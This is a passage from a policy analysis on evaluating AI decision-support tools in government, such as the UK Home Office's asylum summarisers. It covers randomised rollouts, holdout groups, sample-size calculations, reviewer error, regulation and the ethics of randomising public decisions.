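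Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find the Virginia result reassuring about automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a machine. That reassurance may hold for risk scores, but it is less convincing for summaries. A judge can ignore a score without extra work, whereas an official who ignores a summary has to read 50 pages without help. The time pressure that leads judges to forget a score could lead officials to rely more heavily on a summary.

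Suppose that 20 of every 100 summaries are faulty. During a pilot, officials check the summaries carefully against the transcripts and catch 16 of the 20. Two years later, after hundreds of summaries that seemed fine, they check less and catch eight. The number of faulty summaries that get through has tripled, from four to 12 per 100, though the tool's accuracy has not changed.

### When the tool itself changes

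Virginia changed the score between the pilot and the statewide launch, dropping juvenile custody and whether the offender had acted alone, and adding the type of offence. In 2013 the state revised it again, removing employment and marital status. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that this last revision changed sentences or reoffending, as one would expect if most judges were no longer paying much attention to the score.

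Language models change far more often. The asylum tools run on GPT-4o, a model from 2024 that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Suppliers eventually withdraw old models, so the Home Office will have to move to a newer one. The department can also change the prompt, the instructions that tell the model what to put in a summary. According to Open Rights Group, it has refused to publish its prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether the tool that went live is the one officials tested in 2024.

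A newer model will probably make fewer mistakes, but they may be different ones. Officials who have learned that the old model gets dates wrong will check the dates. If the new model gets dates right but sometimes omits what an applicant said about a relative's arrest, they will keep checking dates until they notice the new problem.

### What officials learn from the tool

In the Dane County bail trial, a judge who learned from the printouts could have applied that learning to cases without them, making the two groups of cases harder to compare. Over years of daily use, this learning may matter more than the effect of any single output, and it can make decisions better or worse. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer-support staff who had worked with an AI assistant still handled calls faster during its outages than they had before it was introduced. They seem to have learned from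 its suggestions.

Doctors in Poland may have become worse at finding growths in the colon on their own after they began using AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres before and after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of these examinations beforehand and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Changes in the patients or the workload may explain some of the drop.

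If officials lose skill as they rely on a tool, comparing their decisions with and without it would overstate its benefit. Suppose that officials made mistakes in 15 per cent of cases before they had the tool. Five years later, they make mistakes in 13 per cent of cases with it and 18 per cent when it is switched off. Comparing the two later rates would suggest a gain of five percentage points, but adopting the tool has improved decisions by only two. The other three points reflect how dependent the officials have become on it.

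### Where the saved minutes go

A pilot can show that a tool saves time, but managers decide later how officials use that time. Together, the summary and search tools saved about an hour per asylum claim, which an official could spend on a longer interview. Tuckett found that over 80 per cent of the officials who answered a survey thought they had too little time to interview applicants, and that some officials asked applicants to keep their answers short.

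Managers could also use the hour to raise targets. Suppose an official spends eight hours on each claim and decides five a week. With the tools, a claim takes seven hours. If managers raise the target to six claims a week, the official has six hours and 40 minutes for each, which is 20 minutes too little. Those 20 minutes have to come from work that the tools didn't speed up, such as checking a document or thinking about whether the story is true.

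By July 2025 every unit had the policy search tool, and that month the Home Office raised its productivity targets. Tuckett found no matching emphasis on quality, although no core unit was meeting its quality target. About 84 per cent of the officials surveyed in July believed that senior managers put quantity before quality. There is no evidence that the tool prompted the new targets, and the department later supported them with a time-and-motion study. But the pilots took place in 2024 under the old targets, so their finding that quality was unchanged does not cover officials who have both the tool and a heavier workload.

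### Losing the comparison group

Once every official has a tool, nobody can observe how they would decide without it. An agency can still use audits, second decisions and appeals to measure how many mistakes officials make. But it can't tell whether the tool has raised or lowered that number, because other things change at the same time.

A rise or fall in the number of asylum decisions is weak evidence of whether the tools save time. Open Rights Group, which questions whether they do, calculated that the Home Office made about 42 per cent fewer initial decisions a month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29 per cent. But the backlog of undecided claims had already fallen from nearly 98,000 at the end of 2023 to below 50,000 in November 2025, so officials may have had fewer claims ready to decide.

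Stevenson and Doleac could study Virginia because the score applied only to certain offences, which left other defendants for comparison, and because the sentencing commission recorded every change to its rules. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office uses its tools in every asylum decision, which leaves no obvious comparison group. An institution in this position has to create one deliberately.

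### Rolling out in random order

The easiest time to compare offices with and without the tool is during the rollout. Few agencies can train everyone in the same week, so some offices will get the tool before others. If a lottery decides the order, the offices still waiting are a fair comparison group for those that already have it.

The Home Office's core asylum team has 15 decision-making units. It could have drawn them in random order and given the summary tool to three more units every two months. Three units would have had the tool in the first two months, and 12 would have had it in the seventh and eighth. In each period, evaluators would have compared units with and without the tool, and each unit with its own past.

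Suppose that officials in all the units make mistakes in 15 per cent of cases in spring. In summer, new country guidance confuses everyone, and the error rate rises to 18 per cent in the units still waiting for the tool and 16 per cent in those that have it. A before-and-after comparison of the units with the tool would suggest that it caused one extra mistake per 100 cases, but comparing them with the waiting units shows that it prevented two.

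This requires little more than patience, but 15 units is a small number. The same managers and habits influence all the decisions in a unit. If differences between units account for 2 per cent of the variation in mistakes, reviewing 100 decisions in each of the 15 units gives about as much information as reviewing 500 independent ones. Comparing each unit with its own past recovers some of the lost precision. Randomising individual officials would recover more, although colleagues in the same office may share summaries with each other.

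The comparison ends when the last unit gets the tool, so it can't measure the effects of later changes, such as a shift in how much officials rely on the tool in the third year or the introduction of a new model in the fourth.

### Keeping a holdout

For as long as the agency uses the tool, it keeps a holdout, a small, randomly selected share of cases that officials continue to decide without the AI. Selection can be as simple as it was in Dane County. For example, the system could withhold the tool's output when the last two digits of a case number are between 00 and 04.

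Suppose that an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, holds out 5 per cent of them, and has an error rate of about 15 per cent. The holdout contains 5,000 cases and the other group 95,000. By the formula applied earlier to the asylum pilots, the smallest difference that the agency could reliably detect in a year is

2.8 × √[0.15 × 0.85 × (1/5,000 + 1/95,000)] ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5 percentage points. The result depends mainly on the number of cases in the holdout:

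| Decisions a year | Share held out | Cases decided without the tool | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 | 1.5 points |
| 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 1.1 points |
| 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 4.6 points |
| 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 2.5 points |

A small agency therefore needs a larger share or several years of data. If the agency changed the model during those years, pooling them would average over two different tools.

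These figures assume that the agency learns whether every decision was correct. That is realistic if it accepts a proxy that its records already capture, such as missed court dates or successful appeals. If somebody has to audit each case, the agency should audit all 5,000 in the holdout and about 5,000 of the others, which is enough to detect a difference of 2.0 points. Auditing the remaining 90,000 would lower the detectable difference by only half a point.

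Officials who decide one case in 20 by hand may get worse at it, as the Polish doctors perhaps did, and then comparing the tool with the holdout will make it look better than it is. The agency could instead have a few officials, chosen at random, work entirely without the tool for a year or more. They would keep their skills, but the comparison would depend on how good those few people were. Results from the rollout, when everyone still remembered how to work without the tool, provide a check on either design.

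An agency that has already given a tool to everyone can still start a holdout by withdrawing it from a random share of cases. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both asylum tools. If the department did so and later brought them back, it could restore them unit by unit in random order and get the comparison that the original rollout did not provide.

### Is it fair to withhold the tool?

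The obvious objection to a holdout is that it denies some people a better service. If the tool prevents mistakes, the agency is knowingly letting officials make more mistakes about the people whose case numbers put them in the holdout.

Defenders of holdouts reply that no one yet knows whether the service is better. They are plainly right about the asylum summaries, since the pilot could not have ruled out a large fall in quality. People in the holdout would also get the same treatment every applicant received a year earlier.

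A simple calculation also supports keeping a holdout. Suppose that the tool either prevents or causes 1.5 mistakes per 100 decisions. If it prevents them, holding out 5,000 cases leads to 75 extra mistakes a year. If it causes them and nobody finds out, the other 95,000 cases contain 1,425 extra mistakes a year. Suppose also that a year's holdout were certain to reveal any harm, and that the agency would then withdraw the tool. By the end of the following year, the holdout would be expected to prevent at least as many mistakes as it caused if there was at least about a one in 20 chance that the tool was harmful. Few agencies can be more than 95% sure that a new tool is not harmful.

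The case for withholding a risk score in some families weakens as evidence accumulates that the score helps. Grimon and Mills found that children in Colorado suffered less harm when child-protection teams could see a risk score. If a second trial confirmed this, a county would find it hard to justify hiding the score in 5 per cent of families indefinitely. It could shrink this holdout group, or end the holdout and start a new one when the score changed. It would then be uncertain again whether the tool helps, though usually more likely than before the first trial.

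A holdout also uses staff time. If the tools save an hour per claim, deciding 5,000 asylum claims without them would take about 5,000 extra hours, or roughly a year's work for three full-time officials. Applicants in the holdout might also wait slightly longer. An agency should tell applicants that it is running the comparison, but not which group they are in, because knowing might affect whether they appeal.

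### Testing each new version on stored cases

A holdout takes months to detect a problem, so an agency needs a quicker check before it switches models. It can keep a set of old files, such as 500 asylum interviews, and have experienced staff list the facts in each that a summary must include. When a new version arrives, the agency runs it on the same interviews and counts the listed facts missing from its summaries.

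The agency should look at individual cases as well as totals. Suppose the old version missed an important fact in 75 of 500 interviews and the new version does so in 60. The new version may have fixed 45 of the old failures and introduced 30 new ones. Chance could produce a net gain of 15 from 75 changed results. The agency should also check what the 30 new failures have in common. If most come from interviews through an interpreter in one language, the new version may be worse for those applicants even though the total improved.

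The agency should also run each version several times, since a language model may summarise the same transcript differently each time. It should repeat the test at intervals, even if nobody has announced a change, and add recent interviews so that the collection keeps up with the claims people are making. If a new version fails, the agency needs to be able to keep using the old one, and whether it can depends on its contract with the supplier.

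This test examines the tool alone. A summary can include every listed fact and still mislead by leaving one of them to the last line, and testing on stored cases can't show whether officials notice that fact. So after a major change, the agency should temporarily enlarge the holdout or give the new version to a random half of officials first.

### What the rules require after deployment

M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's budget office issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices that American federal agencies must follow for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and assess its expected benefits and risks. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor its performance, look for harmful effects, and watch for changes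 in the system or the way staff use it. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using any system that did not, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

The memorandum does not require an agency to compare decisions made with and without a tool. An agency could probably satisfy the monitoring duty by showing that the tool's outputs remain accurate, which would reveal little about how officials use them. A summariser might be exempt altogether if the agency argues that a summary is not the principal basis for a decision. The memorandum also does not bind state courts or state benefit offices, which use many of the American risk scores.

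The EU's AI Act classes many systems used in asylum, public benefits and courts as high-risk. Providers must collect performance data throughout a system's life to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Authorities that use these systems must monitor them according to the provider's instructions and report serious problems. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for these uses. The Act as passed in 2024 gives public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in service comply, unless the design changes significantly before then.

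Johari (2026) argues that asylum authorities' existing duties still apply during the delay. The ban on returning people to danger already imposes procedural requirements on any authority that uses AI to build the factual record of a claim. Those requirements protect individual applicants, but a court hearing one person's case will not establish whether a tool has made thousands of other decisions better or worse.

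Like the American memorandum, the Act concerns how the system performs and does not require evidence that officials decide better with it. Some of its provisions would still help an evaluator, such as the requirement that authorities keep a system's logs for at least six months. But asylum appeals in Britain take an average of 67 weeks, and an authority with similar delays that deleted its logs after six months would lose the evidence long before a judge ruled on the case.

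Neither set of rules covers the Home Office. The British government's AI Playbook gives departments guidance on using AI safely, but *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the playbook's principles for these tools. The department has no plans for an independent audit, according to Open Rights Group. Bot Mutiny (2026) reports in *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe* that the department has committed to publishing updated evaluations of the rollout, and that the borders inspectorate has asked the campaigners for information as it chooses next year's topics. Unless the department first withholds the tools from some cases or officials, the updated evaluations will have to compare decisions made in different years, under different targets and for a different mix of applicants.

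## Designing a pilot that can show better decisions

A hypothetical office decides 20,000 disability-benefit claims a year. Its 100 officials each decide about 200 claims from files of forms, medical letters and assessment notes. An AI tool summarises these files and seems to save half an hour per claim. About 15 per cent of decisions are wrong, but managers can only guess at that figure when they plan the pilot.

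### Three conclusions a pilot might support

The office might want to conclude that the tool is faster, that it is faster and no worse, or that it makes decisions better. The table gives the number of claims each group needs for an 80 per cent chance of reaching each conclusion if it is true, assuming for now that reviewers can always tell whether a decision was right.

| Conclusion | What the office has to show | Claims per group |
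|---|---|---|
| Faster | Officials take 30 minutes less per claim | 65 |
| Faster and no worse | They also make at most 2 more mistakes per 100 claims | 3,900 |
| Better | Mistakes fall from 15 to 12 per 100 claims | 2,030 |

The first row assumes that the time spent on a claim has a standard deviation of an hour. The last row comes from the formula

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

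with error rates p₁ = 0.15 and p₂ = 0.12. The middle row is a non-inferiority test with a one-sided 5 per cent threshold, so 2.487 replaces 2.8, and the 2-point margin replaces the difference:

n = 2.487² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ 0.02².

Showing that the tool is no worse takes more claims than showing that it is better, because a 2-point margin is smaller than a 3-point gain. The figure of 3,900 also assumes that the tool has no effect on mistakes. If it prevented three mistakes per 100 claims, about 580 claims per group would be enough to show that it was no worse.

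### Who gets the summaries

The office can give the tool to 50 officials chosen at random, or it can give every official summaries for a random half of their claims. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, first published in December 2024, covers both options. Its main example randomises officials. Randomising cases is the fallback when there are few officials, because switching between two ways of working may confuse people and is unlike everyday use.

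For this office, randomising officials would waste most of the data, because claims decided by the same person are not independent. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of claims by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of claims per official and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between officials. If ρ is 2 per cent, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02, or about 5. The 10,000 claims in each group would then be worth about 2,000 independent ones. Even if each official decided many more claims, 50 officials could never be worth more than 50 ÷ 0.02 = 2,500.

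The office therefore randomises claims, so that each official decides some with a summary and some without, and the differences between officials largely cancel out. The casework system randomly assigns each claim to a group after it has reached an official, so nobody can steer difficult claims towards or away from the tool. Evaluators keep every claim in its original group even if the official ignored the summary. They also check whether the gap between the groups narrows over the months, which could mean that officials are applying what they learned from the summaries to claims without them. Staff remove faulty summaries during the pilot only if the office will also pay someone to do so afterwards.

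### Finding out which decisions were wrong

The right measure depends on why the correct answer is missing, and a disability claim can involve several reasons.

| Why the answer is missing | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has checked a fact | Whether the claimant has savings over the limit | Audit against bank records |
| The file needs interpretation | How far she can walk on most days | Blinded re-decision, with a new examination in some cases |
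| The decision changes what happens next | Whether payments would have kept her out of hospital | Hospital records for everyone in both groups |
| Officials disagree about the standard | Whether needing reminders to eat counts as needing help | Two reviewers, with contested cases reported separately |

Interpretation is the largest problem, so the office's main measure is blinded re-decision of a random sample of granted and refused claims. It uses the other measures as checks on smaller samples.

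### Setting the loss ratio and the margin

A lower error rate can hide a change in who bears the mistakes. Suppose the pilot produces these results:

| Per 100 claims | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 9 | 10 |
| Wrongly paid | 6 | 2 |
| All mistakes | 15 | 12 |
| Weighted total if ℓ = 2 | 24 | 22 |
| Weighted total if ℓ = 5 | 51 | 52 |

The tool is an improvement only if a wrongful refusal is less than four times as bad as a wrongful payment. Managers who choose the loss ratio after seeing this table will be tempted to pick one that favours the tool they have bought, so the office sets ℓ = 2 beforehand, after consulting groups that represent claimants. If both kinds of mistake fell by a fifth, detecting the change in the weighted total would take about 2,250 claims per group, compared with 2,030 without the weighting.

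A margin of two more mistakes per 100 claims would allow 400 more mistakes a year, while the tool would save about 10,000 hours of staff time. Accepting that margin means accepting one more wrong decision for about every 25 hours saved. Managers who find that unacceptable would need to choose a smaller margin and pay for a larger trial.

Their estimate that officials make mistakes in 15 per cent of claims may be too high. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* reviewed heart-disease trials and found that researchers had set 56 per cent of their stated forecasts too high when predicting how often patients on standard care would have a given outcome. If the office's true error rate is only 8 per cent, two more mistakes per 100 claims would be an increase of a quarter. The office can guard against this by setting the margin at 2 percentage points or a seventh of the error rate without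 the tool, whichever is smaller.

### What imperfect reviewers add

Reviewers make mistakes too. Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, give the formula for the rate that an imperfect measure will record. Applied to reviewers who recognise right and wrong decisions 90 per cent of the time, it becomes

recorded error rate = 0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

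The reviewers catch nine in ten real mistakes and wrongly object to one in ten good decisions. A true error rate of 15 per cent appears as 22 per cent, and 12 per cent appears as 19.6. The 3-point difference shrinks to 2.4 points, so the number of claims needed in each group is

2.8² × (0.22 × 0.78 + 0.196 × 0.804) ÷ 0.024² ≈ 4,500.

That is about 2.2 times the original 2,030. The smaller difference alone multiplies the number by about 1.6. The rest of the increase comes from the recorded rates being closer to 50 per cent, where results vary more. If the office had randomised officials, a whole year's claims would have provided less than half the effective sample it needs.

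Lee and colleagues faced this problem in a hospital trial with 2,512 patients, which measured whether doctors had recorded a conversation about what a seriously ill patient wanted from treatment. If people had read all the notes accurately, the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect would have been 5.4 percentage points. With a language-processing program reading them, it was 7.6 points.

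Reviewers' errors can hide a real improvement, as measurement errors did in two medical case studies in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*. Such errors also make it easier to conclude that a tool is no worse. In *Imprecision in tuberculosis infection outcomes*, Grint, White and colleagues (2026) simulated trials of a new vaccine that allowed 25 per cent more infections than the old one. With a perfect infection test, the trials wrongly declared the new vaccine no worse about 2.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 53 per cent when the test was 95 per cent accurate for both infected and uninfected children and the true infection risk was 5 per cent.

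Those trials defined their margin as a ratio of risks, which false positives distort badly. The disability office measures its margin in percentage points, which reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. If it applied the 2-point margin directly to the reviewers' results with 3,900 claims per group, a tool that was truly 2 points worse would pass about 11 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5. Shrinking the margin in the same proportion as the difference, from 2 points to 1.6, corrects this but raises the number of claims needed to about 8,300 per group.

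Reviewers' mistakes also distort the split between wrongful refusals and wrongful payments. In the example above, suppose officials refuse 48 per cent of claims without the tool and 53 per cent with it. Reviewers would record 12.0 and 13.3 wrongful refusals per 100 claims, when the true figures are 9 and 10. To recover the true figures, the office subtracts a tenth of the refusal rate from each recorded figure and divides the result by 0.8.

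### When to stop and when to adopt

The office writes down its rule before the first claim enters the trial. When reviewers have re-decided 4,500 claims from each group (about five and a half months of incoming claims), evaluators calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the error rate.

- If the whole interval shows fewer mistakes with the tool, and the weighted total at ℓ = 2 is also lower, the office adopts the tool as better.
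- If the whole interval shows more mistakes, it withdraws the tool.
- Otherwise, the trial continues to 8,300 claims per group, after about ten months. The office then adopts the tool as faster and no worse if it saves time and the results rule out an increase of more than 2 points. If not, it withdraws the tool.

The office tests each favourable conclusion only once, even if it extends the trial. If managers instead checked the results five times and acted whenever a difference passed the usual 5 per cent threshold, a tool with no effect would have about a 14 per cent chance of seeming to have one. Managers can still halt the trial at once for an obvious fault, such as summaries that include another person's medical history.

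The supplier must not change the model or the prompt while the trial runs, though managers will want to make fixes during it. A minor change to the screen layout is probably harmless, but a new model means the count must start again. If the office adopts the tool, it keeps a holdout group without the tool, so that later versions also have a comparison group.

If each re-decision takes an hour, the first stage takes 9,000 hours, slightly less than the tool would save in a year. Reviewing every passage would have taken Lee and colleagues about 3,000 hours, so they had people read only the 0.8 per cent that their program had flagged. The office could try something similar, but a program that misses the same details as the summary tool would hide the mistakes that the trial is meant to find.

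### Registering the plan

HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's central guidance on evaluation, requires departments to enter every planned, current or completed evaluation in a public registry. They must do so within 12 weeks of approving an evaluation and before collecting any data, according to a supplement to the book, *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research* (Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink). The entry needs little more than a title, the type of evaluation, a short description and an expected publication date.

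This makes it harder to hide an embarrassing result, but an office can still change what counts as success after seeing the results. An office that had registered only those details could find three more mistakes per 100 claims and then say it had always considered an increase of five acceptable.

A full plan published in advance prevents this. The UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) lists recommendations on publishing such plans among the changes in the new edition. HM Treasury calls publication good practice but does not require it. Blumenau and colleagues accept that it may be disproportionate for a small evaluation or impossible when details are sensitive, but they still expect departments to complete, date and store their plans before they begin.

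The disability office should publish its plan, because the results will affect people's incomes. The plan covers the version of the tool, the main measure, the loss ratio, the margin, the sample sizes and the rule for adoption. Blumenau and colleagues also suggest "what if" statements for foreseeable problems. For example, reviewers will decide some claims twice so that the office can estimate their accuracy. If they are right only 80 per cent of the time, detecting a fall from 15 to 12 per cent would take about 9,800 claims per group, nearly the whole year's intake. The office could commit in the plan to pause and improve its reviewing in that case. It can still change the plan if it records what changed and why.

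### Where the government's examples fall short

The UK government gives good general advice on AI trials. It urges departments to consider randomised designs first, plan the evaluation before rollout and repeat it as the tool changes. It draws less careful conclusions from its invented examples.

In one pilot, grant officers use an AI system that flags possible fraud. Officers with the system and officers without it each assess about 20,000 applications. Those with the system reject 10 per cent, and those without it reject 5 per cent. The share of rejected applicants who appeal is the same in both groups, and so is the share who win. The government concludes that officers with the system correctly rejected more applications without rejecting more legitimate ones.

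The second part of that conclusion does not follow. Suppose that a tenth of rejections are wrong in each group and half of the wrongly rejected applicants appeal and win. Then 5 per cent of rejected applicants win in both groups, as in the example. But officers wrongly reject 100 applicants out of 1,000 rejections without the system, and 200 out of 2,000 with it. The system prevents 900 more wrongful grants but adds 100 wrongful refusals, so it is an improvement only if a wrongful refusal is less than nine times as bad as a wrongful grant. Counting successful appeals per application would have revealed the increase in wrongful refusals, because there are 50 successful appeals without the system and 100 with it.

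The government acknowledges in a footnote that some wrongly rejected people never appeal, and suggests that a third group of people could check the decisions directly. It treats this check as optional because it takes time. But re-deciding 400 rejections from each arm of the trial would estimate the share that were wrong to within about three percentage points, and would take 800 reviews in a trial of 40,000 applications.

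In another example, civil servants write briefing notes for ministers with and without a language model. Those with the model take 3 hours 15 minutes per note instead of 4 hours 55 minutes. An independent expert scores the notes blind for accuracy and quality, giving 80 per cent to those written with the model and 81 per cent to the others. The government concludes that the model saved time without reducing quality, though it says the finding is preliminary and needs further testing. The blind scoring is a strength of this design. But the example sets no margin for how much loss of quality would be acceptable, and the government's conclusion, like the Home Office's about its asylum tools, rests on two similar scores from a small sample.

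### Is it acceptable to randomise public decisions?

One objection to random assignment is that the state should not treat people by lottery. Two claimants with the same condition might receive different decisions because only one of their files was assigned a summary. However, random assignment affects how an official reads the file, while the rules and the official's duty to consider each claim stay the same. Claimants are already assigned to officials by chance, without anyone learning from it.

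Equality law also requires public bodies in Britain to consider how their work affects people of different races, sexes and disabilities. A random draw ignores these characteristics, but the tool might still serve some claimants worse, such as those whose medical letters are handwritten. That risk is at least as strong an argument against adopting the tool without a trial as against running one. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty, partly because it had not done enough to check its facial-recognition software for racial or sex bias. The disability trial would be a weak check for small groups, though. If a tenth of claimants had handwritten letters, the first stage would include about 450 of them in each trial group and could reliably detect only differences of about ten percentage points or more. The government advises sampling such groups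 more heavily.

Informed consent, which HM Treasury lists among its ethical principles for evaluation, is harder because people who need the money cannot simply decline to have their claims decided. In the hospital trial, an ethics board allowed Lee and colleagues to enrol patients without consent because the intervention, an email prompting the patient's doctors, carried minimal risk. A summary that could lead to a disabled person losing her income does not obviously meet that standard. The office should take its plan to an ethics committee, tell every claimant about the trial, and let them refuse the AI before the draw. The results will then apply only to people who did not refuse, which matters little if few refuse.

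The office is experimenting on vulnerable claimants, and some people will object to that. But a full rollout would expose all 20,000 to the same untested tool with nobody counting the mistakes. In its grant example, the government reports no ethical reasons against randomising. It would have been better to say that there are some, because an honest applicant wrongly suspected of fraud has a real grievance, but that the reasons for randomising are stronger.

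A trial also creates a duty that a rollout does not, which is to correct the wrong decisions that reviewers find. Among 4,500 claims decided without the tool, reviewers would disagree with officials about 990 times. About 610 of those disagreements would be real mistakes by officials, and about 380 would be the reviewers' own errors. Some claimants were probably refused money they were owed, so a senior official should examine each disagreement once the reviewer's answer is on record and correct the wrong refusals. Waiting until the answer is recorded keeps the corrections from affecting the measurement, and several hundred claimants would be better off because of the trial.

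### What a smaller agency can do

An agency that decides 2,000 claims a year can put 1,000 in each group. If its reviewers are right 90 per cent of the time, it could reliably detect only differences of about 6.5 percentage points or more. The agency has several better options than running that trial and reporting no significant difference.

An agency can run a pilot with other agencies that use the same tool. Ten offices could each randomise their own claims and contribute 450 claims per group, provided they all use the same measure, as HM Treasury advises for programmes made up of many projects.

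If no partners are available, the agency can have two officials decide each claim separately, one with the summary and one without. A third person, who does not know which official had the summary, settles any disagreement before the claimant gets a letter. As in the audit shortcut described earlier, nobody needs to review the claims the two officials agree on.

Suppose that both officials are wrong on 6 claims in every 100, only the one without the summary is wrong on 9, and only the one with it is wrong on 6. Their error rates are then 15 and 12 per cent, and they disagree on 15 claims in 100. If the third person is right 90 per cent of the time, the agency needs

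2.8² × 0.15 ÷ 0.024² ≈ 2,040 claims,

which is about a year's intake. Officials make 2,040 additional decisions and the third person reviews about 300 files, compared with 9,000 re-decisions in the larger office. The saving comes from the officials making some of the same mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, the agency would need about 3,200 claims. Officials may also take more care when they know that a colleague is deciding the same claim, so the results may understate the mistakes that either way of working produces on an ordinary day.

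An agency that cannot afford this can still test the summaries. If experienced staff compare 300 randomly chosen summaries with the files and find no serious omissions, the true rate of serious omissions is probably below 1 per cent. This test does not show how officials use the summaries.

The agency should also report what its data cannot rule out. If the error rates in its two groups of 1,000 were equal, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 4.5 percentage points worse with the tool to 4.5 points better. The agency could truthfully say that the tool saved half an hour per claim, and that it does not know whether decisions got worse. For small evaluations, Blumenau and colleagues allow a short plan kept on file. A British department that wants outside proof of what it intended can email a dated copy to the government's Evaluation Task Force.
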